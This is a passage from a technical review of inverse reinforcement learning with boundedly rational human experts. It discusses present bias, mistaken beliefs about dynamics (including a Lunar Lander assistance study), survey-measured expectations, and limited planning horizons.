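This approach takes a lot of computation. A grid with ten values for each of six unknown quantities requires a million runs of the planner. Each run is also slower than usual, because a naive expert's values depend on the delay as well as the state, and an uncertain expert's values depend on everything they might come to believe. Storing and reusing intermediate results helps only to a limited extent. Rawat and Rust explain that even for an ordinary planner, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables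 that describe a situation.

Faster planning methods do not transfer directly either. They usually rely on a recursive equation that allows a state's value to be computed once and reused for every earlier decision. Skalse and Abate point out that naive and sophisticated planning generally have no such equation, because the weight of a future reward relative to other rewards depends on how far away it is. They also show that a noise-free sophisticated expert can have several self-consistent policies with different values, so the analyst must specify how the expert breaks ties.

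### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested the model by asking people to interpret the same kinds of paths.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above alternatives such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. This shows that people find such explanations natural, but the design encouraged them, because the earlier walks had indicated what the walker liked and temptation was on the list of options.

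In the second experiment, people saw a single walk with no history, did not know whether the walker was well informed, and wrote explanations in their own words. There were 31 responses for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. Temptation was now a less common explanation than false beliefs or simple preferences. For example, people suggested that Alice had not known about the nearer donut shop or liked the farther one better, and that Beth had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The three highest-scoring kinds of explanation for each path were the same for the model as for people, and the model also ranked time inconsistency below the other two.

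Bayes' rule favours explanations that work for a wide range of values over those that work only for a narrow one. In the simplified example, if the value of the cafe could be anything from 0 to 100, Alice's inconsistency explains her path only for values between 20 and 30, a tenth of the range. With the nearer donut shop on the map, Beth's inconsistency explains her path only for values between about 27 and 30. A time-consistent Alice who had not heard of the nearer shop would follow the same path for any value below 15.6.

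In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker on three occasions. The walker ate at the donut shop twice and once took Beth's detour to the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The model by Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the cafe, and this probability rises if the prior makes high noise less likely. Of the participants, 54 per cent inferred a preference for the cafe.

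This result is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a 95 per cent margin of 7 percentage points, but 7 points is about one standard error for 27 people out of 50. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 40 to 68 per cent, so the data are compatible with a majority for either restaurant. The two percentages also measure different things. If every judge had thought the cafe was 59 per cent likely to be the favourite and named the likelier option, all 50 would have named the cafe. The experiment does show that many people reject the rule that whatever someone chooses most often is what they value most.

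### Human judgement as the standard of correctness

The researchers drew the walks in these experiments themselves, so there was no real Alice whose preferences they could check the model's and the judges' inferences against. Evans and colleagues justify using human judgement by arguing that people are good at inferring what others want in simple, familiar situations. This is reasonable for a choice of lunch, but people and the model could make the same mistake, for instance by attributing a choice to temptation when it had another cause. Their agreement would then not be evidence that the model was right. The paper lists finding another standard as one of two priorities for future work, along with applications in more realistic settings.

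A different kind of objection is that a single short path is ambiguous. The model handles this fairly well by giving each explanation a probability, and these probabilities roughly match how plausible people find the explanations. For an assistant deciding whether to recommend the cafe, a wide spread of probabilities is more useful than a confident error, because the assistant can tell that it should ask or keep watching. Further observations can narrow down the explanations. If Carl takes the detour again the next day, after learning that the noodle shop has closed for good, wanting noodles no longer explains the detour.

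Observing more walks cannot resolve some ambiguities, such as the trade-off between k and the value of the cafe. Economists have studied these limits closely because they try to measure time inconsistency from real behaviour.

### Can choices reveal how present-biased someone is?

Economists usually replace the hyperbola with a simpler formula, *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. An immediate reward counts in full, and a reward at delay t is multiplied by b × δᵗ, where δ is the ordinary discount factor per step and b is a present-bias factor that lowers the value of every delayed reward. (Economists write β for b, but here β stands for the rationality parameter.) If b = 1, the person is time-consistent.

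Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that if the reward of one option is fixed at zero, then for any values of b and δ, exactly one reward function reproduces a sophisticated expert's observed choices. Even unlimited data of this kind therefore cannot show whether the expert is present-biased.

To get further, the analyst must add an assumption about rewards. A common one is that two situations offer the same immediate reward but differ in their later consequences. For example, two groups of smokers may enjoy a cigarette equally, while a family history of lung disease makes the expected harm greater for one group. If that group smokes less, the difference shows how much weight smokers give to the future. Each such assumption yields one equation in b and δ. Abbring and colleagues show that two of these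 equations usually leave only a finite number of possible pairs. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) reaches a unique answer with a different argument, which also covers sophisticated experts and problems with a fixed end date.

In practice, b and δ are hard to estimate separately because a choice between now and later depends mainly on their product, bδ. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product well but each factor only poorly. A person with b = 0.75 and δ = 0.96 and another with b = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 both multiply tomorrow's reward by 0.72. They differ in how they compare tomorrow with the day after, but everyday behaviour contains few direct choices between those two days. The mathematics is also easy to get wrong. Fang and Wang published an identification proof in 2015, together with a study of present bias in decisions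 about mammograms, and Abbring and Daljord later showed that the proof was incorrect.

Putting off a task looks like a more direct sign of present bias. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, a person had nine days to do a task and did it on the last one. Suppose this person is naive with k = 1, the work has a utility of −1, and the reward R comes a day after the work. Doing the task today is worth −1 + R/2, and doing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + R/3. Waiting until tomorrow looks better each day if R is less than 3, and the task is still worth doing on the last day if R is more than 2. The person's behaviour over the nine days therefore implies that R is between 2 and 3.

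This assumes that the analyst knows the bias and how burdensome the work is. If the burden varies from day to day in ways the analyst cannot see, a person who waits might just be hoping for an easier day. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) examines this problem for sophisticated and fully naive people. It finds that estimating present bias from timing alone requires detailed assumptions about the shape of the payoff distribution, and that these assumptions usually have no convincing economic justification. People also delay for reasons that don't involve discounting. Chebolu and Dayan, in *Procrastination as temporal decision making*, mention people who deliberately put off a task because they expect to fail at it.

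### Changes of mind and commitments

Time inconsistency means abandoning plans, so the obvious evidence for it is a plan followed by a change of mind. In a 1998 experiment, Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack a week in advance, and about half chose a healthy one. When the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again on the day, only about 20 per cent chose a healthy one.

*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that a consistent person could behave in this way. Suppose that on 80 per cent of days someone prefers the unhealthy snack by 1, and on the other 20 per cent they already feel overfull and prefer the healthy snack by 5. In advance they don't know which kind of day it will be. The healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so they choose it, and then switch to the unhealthy one 80 per cent of the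 time. For a broad class of preferences, Strack and Taubinsky prove that changes of mind rule out consistency only if the preference between some pair of options reverses every time, which rarely happens in real data.

Their argument also applies to Alice. Her stop at the donut shop might reflect temptation, but she might also have become hungrier on the way, or smelled fresh donuts and learned that they were good that day. The model by Evans and colleagues does not include changes of taste, so it can explain her stop only by inconsistency, false beliefs or noise.

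Beth's detour is better evidence. She accepted a longer walk to keep herself away from an option. A consistent person would have no reason to do that, even if their tastes might change on the way, because they trust their future choices and lose nothing by keeping the option open. Strack and Taubinsky confirm that paying to restrict one's later choices is incompatible with time consistency, though it does not show how strong the inconsistency is. Abbring and colleagues also recommend building estimates around reversals and commitments, but say they know of no one who has formally used commitment in this type of model. The smoker who accepts an offer to lock the cigarettes away provides the same kind of evidence. Only people who are at least partly sophisticated provide it, since someone as naive as Alice sees no need for a lock.

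To measure the strength of the bias, Strack and Taubinsky suggest asking people how much they would pay for one option over another, first in advance and again on the day. The payment should be something whose value does not change with hunger or mood, such as money that arrives much later. Suppose that in the morning Alice would give up $4 of next year's money to have the cafe rather than the donut, but at the shop door she would want $2 in compensation for the same swap. The analyst can compare the two amounts because both are in next year's money. More than one such pair of answers is needed, though, to separate present bias from random changes in appetite.

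### When the bias is known but the reward is not

Skalse and Abate prove that even if the analyst knows the expert's discount function exactly, the rewards can still be too ambiguous for giving advice. Suppose the smoker's cigarette brings 3 today and −5 tomorrow, while a gym session brings −1 today and 3 tomorrow. With k = 1, each is worth 0.5 at the moment of choice, so the smoker chooses each equally often when it is offered. Without discounting, however, the cigarette is worth −2 and the gym session 2.

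An analyst who sees only that a person keeps choosing some activity, and does not know when its benefits and harms arrive, cannot tell these two cases apart. A choice made a day ahead would distinguish them, because at that point the cigarette is worth about −0.2 and the gym session is still worth 0.5. But Skalse and Abate show that this kind of ambiguity exists in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps. For any true reward function, some other one produces the same hyperbolic behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the hyperbolic and exponential discount functions happen to agree over the first step. An assistant designed to help people act as they would if they were consistent therefore needs the right reward function.

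Modelling time inconsistency also requires deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences count as what they want. Evans and colleagues choose the undiscounted rewards, so on their account Alice wants the cafe even while she eats the donut. Most people would judge the smoker the same way. However, the behaviour alone gives no reason to favour the self that plans over the self that eats, and Skalse and Abate note that once preferences change with time, there is no longer a single clear sense in which one policy is better than another.

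### How far to trust the formula

Other models of temptation don't rely on a discount curve alone. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models a person as a compromise between two decision systems with different rewards and discount rates. Only the patient system gives much weight to distant rewards, so long-range plans follow its goals, while choices with immediate effects also serve the impulsive system. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), a study of recommender systems, gives each item separate scores for how much it enriches the user and how much it tempts them. The user chooses by a weighted sum of the two, but only the enrichment score represents what they really want.

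Each of these biases can explain why Alice stops for a donut, but the remedy isn't always the same. If she is a hyperbolic discounter, ordering lunch an hour earlier solves the problem, because the donut appeals to her less when it is further away in time. If the donut has a fixed temptation score regardless of the delay, ordering early changes nothing, and she would do better not to see the donuts on the menu.

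The hyperbolic pattern in people's choices may come partly from the difficulty of the calculations rather than from impatience. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) gave people questions about delayed payments and similar calculations with no delay. The pattern appeared in nearly the same form in both. It was stronger in people whose choices were inconsistent or who felt unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the questions more complicated. A value of k estimated from such questions may therefore be a poor guide to how someone behaves outside a donut shop, where there is little to calculate.

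An analyst could try to measure k for each person on a task with known rewards, then keep it fixed while inferring unknown ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes a way to estimate the discount function from the moments when a person switches from one action to another. The method assumes both actions are equally good at that instant and adjusts the discount function until their computed values match. It also assumes the person plans optimally for that discount function, so any other bias would distort the estimate. The estimate also has to carry over to other times and tasks. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured people's discounting repeatedly and found that it varied systematically within the same person, so a k measured one week may be wrong the next.

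## Estimating the expert's mistaken picture of how actions work

In the lunch example, Carl was wrong about whether a shop was open. People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. Dan is playing a flying game with inverted controls, in which pressing "up" makes the plane descend, but he thinks it makes the plane climb. A balloon is one step above him and a ring is one step below, and he wants to reach one of them. He presses "up" and the plane sinks to the ring.

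Suppose Dan's target is worth 3 to him, the other object is worth nothing, and β is 1. He presses the button that he thinks leads to his target 95 per cent of the time. After he presses "up" once, an analyst who assumes that Dan understands the controls gets odds of 20 to 1 that he wants the ring, while an analyst who knows what Dan believes gets the same odds that he wants the balloon. If he presses "up" again in the same situation, both odds rise to 400 to 1.

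Dan's *internal dynamics* are the dynamics he believes in. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate internal dynamics from behaviour. They assume that actions which look poor in the real world may be close to the best available in the world the person imagines. Their examples are hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road. They also cite a classic study which found that people tend to underestimate or ignore inertia when judging the paths of moving objects.

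The analyst cannot identify Dan's mistake from his presses alone, because someone who understood the controls and wanted the ring would press "up" just as often. Reddy and colleagues therefore begin with tasks whose rewards they know. If the analyst asks Dan to fly to the balloon and he presses "up", the analyst can infer what he thinks the button does.

### Working out beliefs from known goals

Analysts usually learn dynamics by recording which state follows each action. Here, that record would only show that the game moves the plane down. The analyst has to infer what Dan expected from his choices.

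Reddy and colleagues assume that the expert is noisily rational with β = 1, but calculates the value of each action using the internal dynamics T. For a training task i with known reward function Rᵢ, the values satisfy

Qᵢ(s,a) = E[Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γVᵢ(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′|s,a)

Vᵢ(s) = log Σ exp(Qᵢ(s,a))

where the sum runs over the available actions. Together these form the *soft Bellman equation*. It is "soft" because V is a smoothed version of the largest Q. With two options worth 3 and 0, V is 3.05, and with two options worth 3 each, it is 3.69. Each task has its own Q, but all tasks share the same T, since what someone believes about the controls does not depend on where they want to go.

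The algorithm then searches for the T and the Qs that minimise

−Σ log P(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ²

The first sum covers the observed actions and is small when the Qs explain them well. In the second, δ is the Bellman error, the gap between Qᵢ(s,a) and the value the soft Bellman equation gives for it, and ρ sets the weight on this error.

Suppose the analyst knows that Dan's task is to reach the balloon, with a reward of 3, and Dan presses "up" 95 per cent of the time. To explain this, Q must be about 3 higher for "up" than for "down". But under the real dynamics "up" takes him away from the balloon, so the Bellman equation gives 0 for "up" and 3 for "down". No Q can both predict his behaviour well and keep the Bellman errors small under these dynamics. Changing T so that "up" moves the plane up makes both the prediction error and the Bellman error small.

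How often Dan presses the button also affects the estimate. If he pressed "up" only 73 per cent of the time, the algorithm would estimate that he is two-thirds sure that "up" means up. He might instead be certain of this and press carelessly, but fixing β at 1 rules out that explanation.

By penalising the Bellman error, the analyst avoids re-solving the whole planning problem for every candidate T. Economists use the same method to estimate rewards in problems with many states, as Rawat and Rust show in their survey. In tasks with continuous positions and speeds, Reddy and colleagues represent the Qs with small neural networks, check the Bellman equation only at a random sample of states, and use a T that predicts a single next state for each action.

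Once the analyst has T, the last step is to run ordinary IRL on a new task, using T in place of the real dynamics. If Dan then presses "up" and his goal is unknown, the analyst infers that he wants to go up.

### Why one task is not enough

With only one training task, many different beliefs fit the behaviour equally well. Reddy and colleagues point out that the algorithm may then settle on internal dynamics in which every action leads straight to the goal, wherever the person is. Someone who believed this would have no reason to prefer one button to another. But a slightly different belief, that only the buttons the person tends to press lead straight to the goal, would fit any record of behaviour.

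This explanation is harder to defend when the analyst observes Dan on several tasks. If Dan presses "up" when his target is above him and "down" when it is below, the analyst cannot explain both choices by assuming he believes "up" always leads to the target.

A rough count shows how much data this might take. On a 7 × 7 grid with four actions, a policy for one task contains 147 free probabilities, three for each square. Completely general internal dynamics contain 9,408, or 48 for each of the 196 combinations of square and action, because each combination could lead to any of the 49 squares. Even 49 tasks, one for each possible target, supply only 7,203 probabilities. Less data may be enough in practice, since the analyst mostly needs to know which square the person expects to reach, not every exact probability.

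Reddy and colleagues also reduce the number of unknowns with an *action-intent prior*. It assumes that when the person takes action a, they expect the real effect of some available action, which may be a different one:

T(s′|s,a) = Σ T_real(s′|s,a_int) × f(a_int|s,a)

Here a_int is the action the person would have chosen if they had understood the real dynamics, and f is the probability of each such action given the one they took. Dan presses "up" expecting the plane to rise, but "down" is the action that makes it rise, so f(down|up) = 1. This prior rules out believed jumps across the grid, because every expected square must be one step away. It also cuts the unknowns from 9,408 to 588, which equals the number of probabilities that four tasks supply. However, it cannot represent a belief in effects that no real action has, such as stopping instantly on ice.

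### Simulated users with scrambled controls

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with simulated users who had mixed up the four direction buttons. One user mixed them up the same way on every square, while another's confusion varied from square to square. The algorithm used 1,000 attempts per training task to estimate what each user thought the buttons did. Its accuracy rose with the number of training tasks and was much higher for the first user. The action-intent prior also helped for that user but had mixed effects for the other.

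In a second test, the simulated user had to move a point to a target. The arrow keys controlled acceleration, but the user believed that they controlled velocity and that there was no inertia, so the user overshot and either swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The algorithm recovered both mistaken beliefs.

In a third test, Reddy and colleagues checked whether the estimated beliefs improve inference about rewards. They used the grid with the buttons scrambled the same way everywhere. They inferred a reward function from the user's behaviour, found the best policy for it, and measured how much true reward that policy collected. Standard IRL, which assumes the user knows the real dynamics, failed to learn the right rewards, while IRL with the estimated internal dynamics learned accurate ones.

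Reddy and colleagues also tried inferring the rewards and the beliefs at the same time, using an algorithm adapted from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016). It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues connect this gap with a theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's rewards from their way of planning. The two-stage method avoids the problem because it also uses tasks with known rewards.

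All these users planned well under false beliefs, so the tests show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not whether people's mistakes have this form.

### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues studied real people using Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft with a main engine and two side thrusters and tries to land between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine training tasks. Twelve people practised for 9 to 18 rounds and then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants.

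When the player pressed a button, the assistance program used the estimated internal dynamics to calculate where the player expected the craft to go next. It then carried out the action that would actually take the craft closest to that position. In Dan's game, it would respond to "up" by pressing "down". The program needs only an estimate of what the player expects the next action to do, not the player's goal.

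The estimate came from unassisted play. The game's physics depend on seven settings, such as engine power and game speed, and the researchers looked for the settings under which people's choices would have made the most sense. Game speed mattered far more than the others, so for the reported results they varied only game speed and kept the other six at their defaults. The best fit was a game slower than the real one. This matched how people played. They seemed to act as if gravity were weaker than it was, which led to frequent crashes.

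With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also switched between actions faster, at 84 actions a minute compared with 18, which helped them keep the craft stable. The table gives their average agreement with some statements on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
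| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The first two rows show that the craft now did what the players meant it to do, and that they did not feel the program carried out their actions any less faithfully, even though it was replacing some of their button presses. The small rise in the second row is not statistically significant.

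### Slow beliefs or slow reactions?

These results show that the assistance worked, but they are only indirect evidence about what the players believed. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent. A slower craft is easier to land even for someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly. The study did not separate these explanations, which it could have done by comparing the assistance with a version of the game that simply runs more slowly, or by pausing the game and asking players to mark where the craft would be a second later.

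Reddy and colleagues suggest that players may instead know the real dynamics but find them too complicated to plan with, and so plan with a simpler version. This makes little difference to a program that assists the player, since it only has to predict what the player is trying to do. It matters more to someone who wants to correct the mistake, because explaining the physics would not help a player who already knows it.

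The estimate also depends on the reward function that the researchers assumed for the training tasks. This function gave a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing, and penalties for speed, tilt and movement away from the landing site. A player who didn't mind a fast descent might look much like one who thought the game was slower than it was. The researchers told participants the rules, but nobody checked that participants weighted the parts of the score as assumed.

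The user study did not involve inferring an unknown reward function, so all the evidence that estimated beliefs help with that task comes from the simulated grid.

The method is also limited in how complex a belief it can estimate. The researchers say that their internal models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and that larger models would need better ways to rule out false explanations. Data is another constraint. The simulations used 1,000 attempts per task, while each person supplied five, so the researchers pooled data from earlier participants to assist later ones. They got the same result when they refitted the model to each person's own play, so either the players shared the same misconception or the data were too coarse to show differences between them.

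The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed. Dan would probably notice within a few presses that his controls are inverted, and his presses before and after noticing would then point to different internal dynamics. Reddy and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for people who have practised with a system and still find it hard to control. The lander players fit this description fairly well, since their average agreement with "I improved over time" was only 3.08 without assistance.

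### Games with an undisputed reward

The training reward is more credible when the expert clearly wants one thing. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025), who assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, they could estimate what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They argue that players serve suboptimally because these beliefs are distorted. They still had to assume that the beliefs follow a formula with a limited number of parameters, because otherwise there would be too many unknowns, as with a single task on the grid.

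Few decisions outside games have a reward that everyone agrees on, and an analyst can't infer a smoker's beliefs about cigarettes from their beliefs about a game's controls. In such cases the analyst has to estimate beliefs and rewards from the same behaviour, or find out about the beliefs in another way.

### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Herman and colleagues developed joint estimation for a different purpose. IRL requires the dynamics, and a short record of behaviour may not contain enough examples to estimate them, but the expert's choices also provide evidence about the dynamics. If an experienced driver always avoids a certain road, the road is probably slow, even if the analyst has no record of anyone driving on it. Reddy and colleagues note that this approach, as Herman and colleagues tested it, requires the expert's beliefs to match the real dynamics. *Bayesian Inverse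 Transition Learning* (2024) goes further, using the choices of near-optimal experts to refine an estimate of the true dynamics. This makes sense for a good driver, but applied to Dan, it would wrongly suggest that pressing "up" moves the plane up.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the expert's beliefs to differ from reality by an amount that the analyst controls. Their method chooses a reward function and internal dynamics T to maximise the average of

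log P(a|s) + λ log T(s′|s,a)

over the recorded actions and the states that followed them. The first term is high if the reward function and the beliefs explain what the expert did. The second is high if the expert's beliefs predict what really happened. The weight λ expresses how accurate the analyst thinks those beliefs are.

Without the second term, the analyst could not tell a large reward from false optimism about getting it. Someone who keeps entering a competition might value the prize at 30 and think they have a 10 per cent chance of winning, or value it at 10 and think they have a 30 per cent chance. Both give an expected reward of 3. If λ is large and people really win 10 per cent of the time, the method favours the first explanation.

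But λ is an assumption about the expert, and what the analyst infers about Dan depends on it. The record contains "up" followed by a descent. If λ is large, the analyst infers that Dan expected the descent and therefore wanted the ring. If λ is zero, the record fits his wanting the ring and his wanting the balloon equally well. No value of λ leads to the correct conclusion that he wants the balloon and misunderstands the controls. To reach it, the analyst would need some independent reason to think that Dan's beliefs are wrong. Wei and colleagues say only that their prior eases the ambiguity "to some extent".

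They were mainly interested in a different benefit. When λ is large, the data determine T in familiar situations but not elsewhere, and the fitting procedure then makes T pessimistic about unfamiliar situations. A policy trained under T therefore avoids relying on model errors that make actions look better than they are. On simulated robots, this approach outperformed earlier methods that also learn from a fixed set of recordings. This makes joint estimation more useful for imitating skilled experts, but the experiments do not test whether it can recover a person's false beliefs.

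Many recent methods are *model-free*, meaning they don't estimate the dynamics and work directly from recorded sequences of state, action and next state. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume that the expert expects what usually happens, which economists call *rational expectations*. Dan violates this assumption, so a model-free method would infer that he wants the ring. Rawat and Rust add that there has been relatively little work on how to tell whether people choose badly because they have false beliefs or because they cannot work out the best action.

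### Asking people what they believe

Asking people is a more direct way to learn about their beliefs. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists should do this routinely, because choices alone are often compatible with many combinations of preferences and beliefs. He also finds it implausible that people usually hold correct beliefs. They have to learn the odds from limited data, as researchers do, and even economists disagree about how much education raises earnings.

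Manski's main example is the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, and researchers have taken this as evidence that proposers value fairness. Suppose the sum is $10. A proposer who cares only about money, and thinks that the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 50 per cent for an offer of nothing to 100 per cent for $5, will offer $2.50. An equally selfish proposer who thinks it rises steadily from 0 to 100 per cent as the offer goes from nothing to $10 will offer $5. A proposer who values fairness and has the first set of beliefs will also offer $5. Manski combines two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs, and four of the six combinations lead to an even split.

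A researcher could tell these last two people apart by asking them how likely they think the other player is to accept various offers. But this would not always be enough, because a selfish proposer and a fair one would both offer half if they held Manski's remaining set of beliefs, in which acceptance is certain at $5 but its probability falls quickly for lower offers.

Surveys now often ask people how likely they think future events are. The US Health and Retirement Study, for example, asks people for the percentage chance that they will live to be 75 or more. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews studies that combine answers like these with records of choices. The procedure is the same as in ordinary IRL, except that the planner uses the probabilities people report instead of those observed in the population.

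Measuring a smoker's beliefs can change what an analyst infers about the smoker's preferences. Suppose the smoker gets 3 units of pleasure from a cigarette and smokes on nine days out of ten. With β = 1, this implies that smoking seems better to the smoker by 2.2, so the expected harm must count for only 0.8. If the harm has a probability of 0.5 and the analyst assumes that the smoker knows this, the smoker must weigh the harm at only 1.6. But if the smoker says that the probability is 0.1, the weight must be 8. With correct beliefs, someone who cared this much about the harm would value abstaining at 1 more than smoking, so the analyst can infer that the smoker's preferences favor abstaining without assuming any inconsistency.

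Wang (2014), in *Dynamic Implications of Subjective Expectations*, found an effect of this kind in real data on when adult smokers quit. When judging how long they would live, the smokers gave less weight to their health and their smoking than mortality data justify. Once the model used their own estimates, they turned out to care more about their health and to be more forward-looking than a model with rational expectations had implied. The study covered current and former smokers over 50 (Wang's summary for LSE, 2014), so younger people might differ. The result also doesn't apply to every smoker, since some know the risks and smoke anyway.

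False assumptions about beliefs can also reverse a policy recommendation. Koşar and O'Dea describe a study by Kapor and colleagues (2020) of a US school district where parents could benefit from ranking schools strategically. Many parents were wrong about their children's chances of admission. Using the beliefs parents reported, Kapor and colleagues estimated that families would be better off under a system that rewards honest rankings. A planner who assumed parents knew the true chances would have concluded that the change would make families worse off.

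Survey answers have problems too. People answer 0, 50 or 100 per cent suspiciously often. Some of these answers are rounded, and 50 may mean that the person has no idea. Answers to other questions are hard to translate into a model. One German survey asks migrants how long they want to stay, and researchers who used it had to assume that each answer represents the median of what that migrant expects.

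Beliefs may also change with the situation the analyst wants to predict. Koşar and O'Dea warn that if a model does not describe how people form beliefs, its predictions will hold those beliefs fixed. In a 2026 draft, Bonhomme and Denis address this by using repeated surveys of the same people to estimate how spending responds to beliefs about future income. They use this estimate to predict the effect of an income tax that would change both current income and those beliefs. In Italian data, beliefs affected the predicted change in spending.

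Surveys work best for beliefs that people can put into numbers, such as their chances of living to 75. Someone playing the lander game probably could not say how far a short burst of the thruster will push the craft, even though every press depends on some expectation about it. Behaviour on tasks with known goals is likely to be more informative about beliefs like these. Reddy and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the same approach to study how young children think the physical world works, without asking them to explain it.

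## Modelling limited attention, limited planning, risk aversion and learning

Dan pressed the wrong button because he misunderstood the controls. People who understand a situation well can still act in ways that lead ordinary IRL to infer the wrong preferences, because they plan only a few steps ahead, overlook something, avoid risk, or are still learning what they like. Modelling each of these requires a different change to the planner.

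### Planning only a few steps ahead

A *myopic* expert ignores everything that happens more than h steps from now. The number h is the planning horizon, and the value of an action becomes

Qₕ(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γ max Qₕ₋₁(s′,a′)]

where the maximum runs over the next action a′ and Q₀ is zero.

On Nora's street, the tea shop is one step to the left of square 2 and the bookshop is three steps to the right. With a horizon of three, she compares 4 with 6.4 and turns right. With a horizon of two, her plan ends on square 4, just short of the bookshop, so a step right looks worthless and she turns left. An analyst who assumes that she plans the whole walk concludes that the bookshop is worth less than 4/0.64 = 6.25 to her. It might be worth 10 or 10,000, since she would turn left in either case. This myopia differs from impatience, because an impatient Nora would still walk to the bookshop if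 it were good enough.

Evans and colleagues extended their method to such experts in a workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015). According to a summary by Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, the paper covers two kinds of myopic expert and a third that plans approximately, using random simulations. In simple everyday scenarios, IRL algorithms that assume an optimal expert make mistaken inferences about all three, and the errors can be arbitrarily large.

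A short planning horizon is a crude model of limited computation. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use it this way in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, where a simulated myopic expert walks straight to a nearby reward and never notices a much larger one. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* points out that the time needed to plan perfectly under uncertainty grows exponentially or worse with problem size, and that people make systematic errors even on small laboratory problems that a computer solves easily.

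### Estimating how far someone plans

The analyst rarely knows the horizon in advance. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat it as one more unknown. They give the expert a computation budget n, which might be a number of steps to look ahead or a number of positions to examine, and average over its possible values:

P(a|s) = Σ P(n|η) × P(a|s,R,n)

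Here η describes how often the expert uses each budget. The analyst looks for the R and η that best explain the observed actions.

Suppose the analyst thinks that Nora's horizon is equally likely to be two or three, and that the bookshop is equally likely to be worth 10 or 5. With β = 1, one left turn lowers the probability that the bookshop is worth 10 to 39 per cent. An analyst who was sure of the longer horizon would lower it to 11 per cent. If Nora's horizon never changes and she turns left on ten walks in a row, the first analyst's probability rises back to 49 per cent, because the short horizon is by then far more likely than the long one, and under a short horizon her walks contain no information about the bookshop.

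Jacob and colleagues average over budgets without running the planner separately for each one. They use *anytime* algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can be stopped at any point. A search that looks 20 steps ahead has already looked 1, 2 and 3 steps ahead, so a single run supplies the predictions for every smaller budget.

They also give a case that neither a change of reward nor noise can explain. Someone in a maze prefers an orange goal to a blue one when both are easy to reach. In another maze, the orange goal is no further away but the route to it is harder to find, and the person goes to the blue one. Noisy rationality depends only on the true value of each action, which is the same in both mazes, so it predicts the same choice in both. A model of a planner with limited search predicts the switch to blue.

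In their first experiment, Jacob and colleagues simulated five walkers who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. They judged the squares at the edge of their search by a rule of thumb based on the exits' rewards and distances. The researchers included this rule in their model of the walkers and fitted the rewards and search depths to the walkers' behaviour. The table shows how often each model predicted a walker's next move.

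| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No search | 5% |
| Search of 20 steps for everyone | 16% |
| Noisy rationality with fitted β | 20% |
| Fitted search depth | 44% |

The method recovered the five depths almost perfectly. The fitted β hardly differed between walkers, so it could not be used to tell who planned further. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to poor estimates of the exits' rewards, though some must come from the walkers' randomness. If they are right, the method measured planning depth well but was poor at estimating rewards, which is the usual purpose of IRL.

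Their two experiments with human data don't settle this. In chess, the reward is winning, so it didn't have to be inferred. The researchers first learned how good each position is from about 6 million moves, then estimated budgets from another 75,000. When budgets were fitted to groups of players with similar ratings, the method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for an earlier method that adjusts how much players rely on search, and 42.1 per cent for imitation without search. The gain is small, but the budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, which makes sense.

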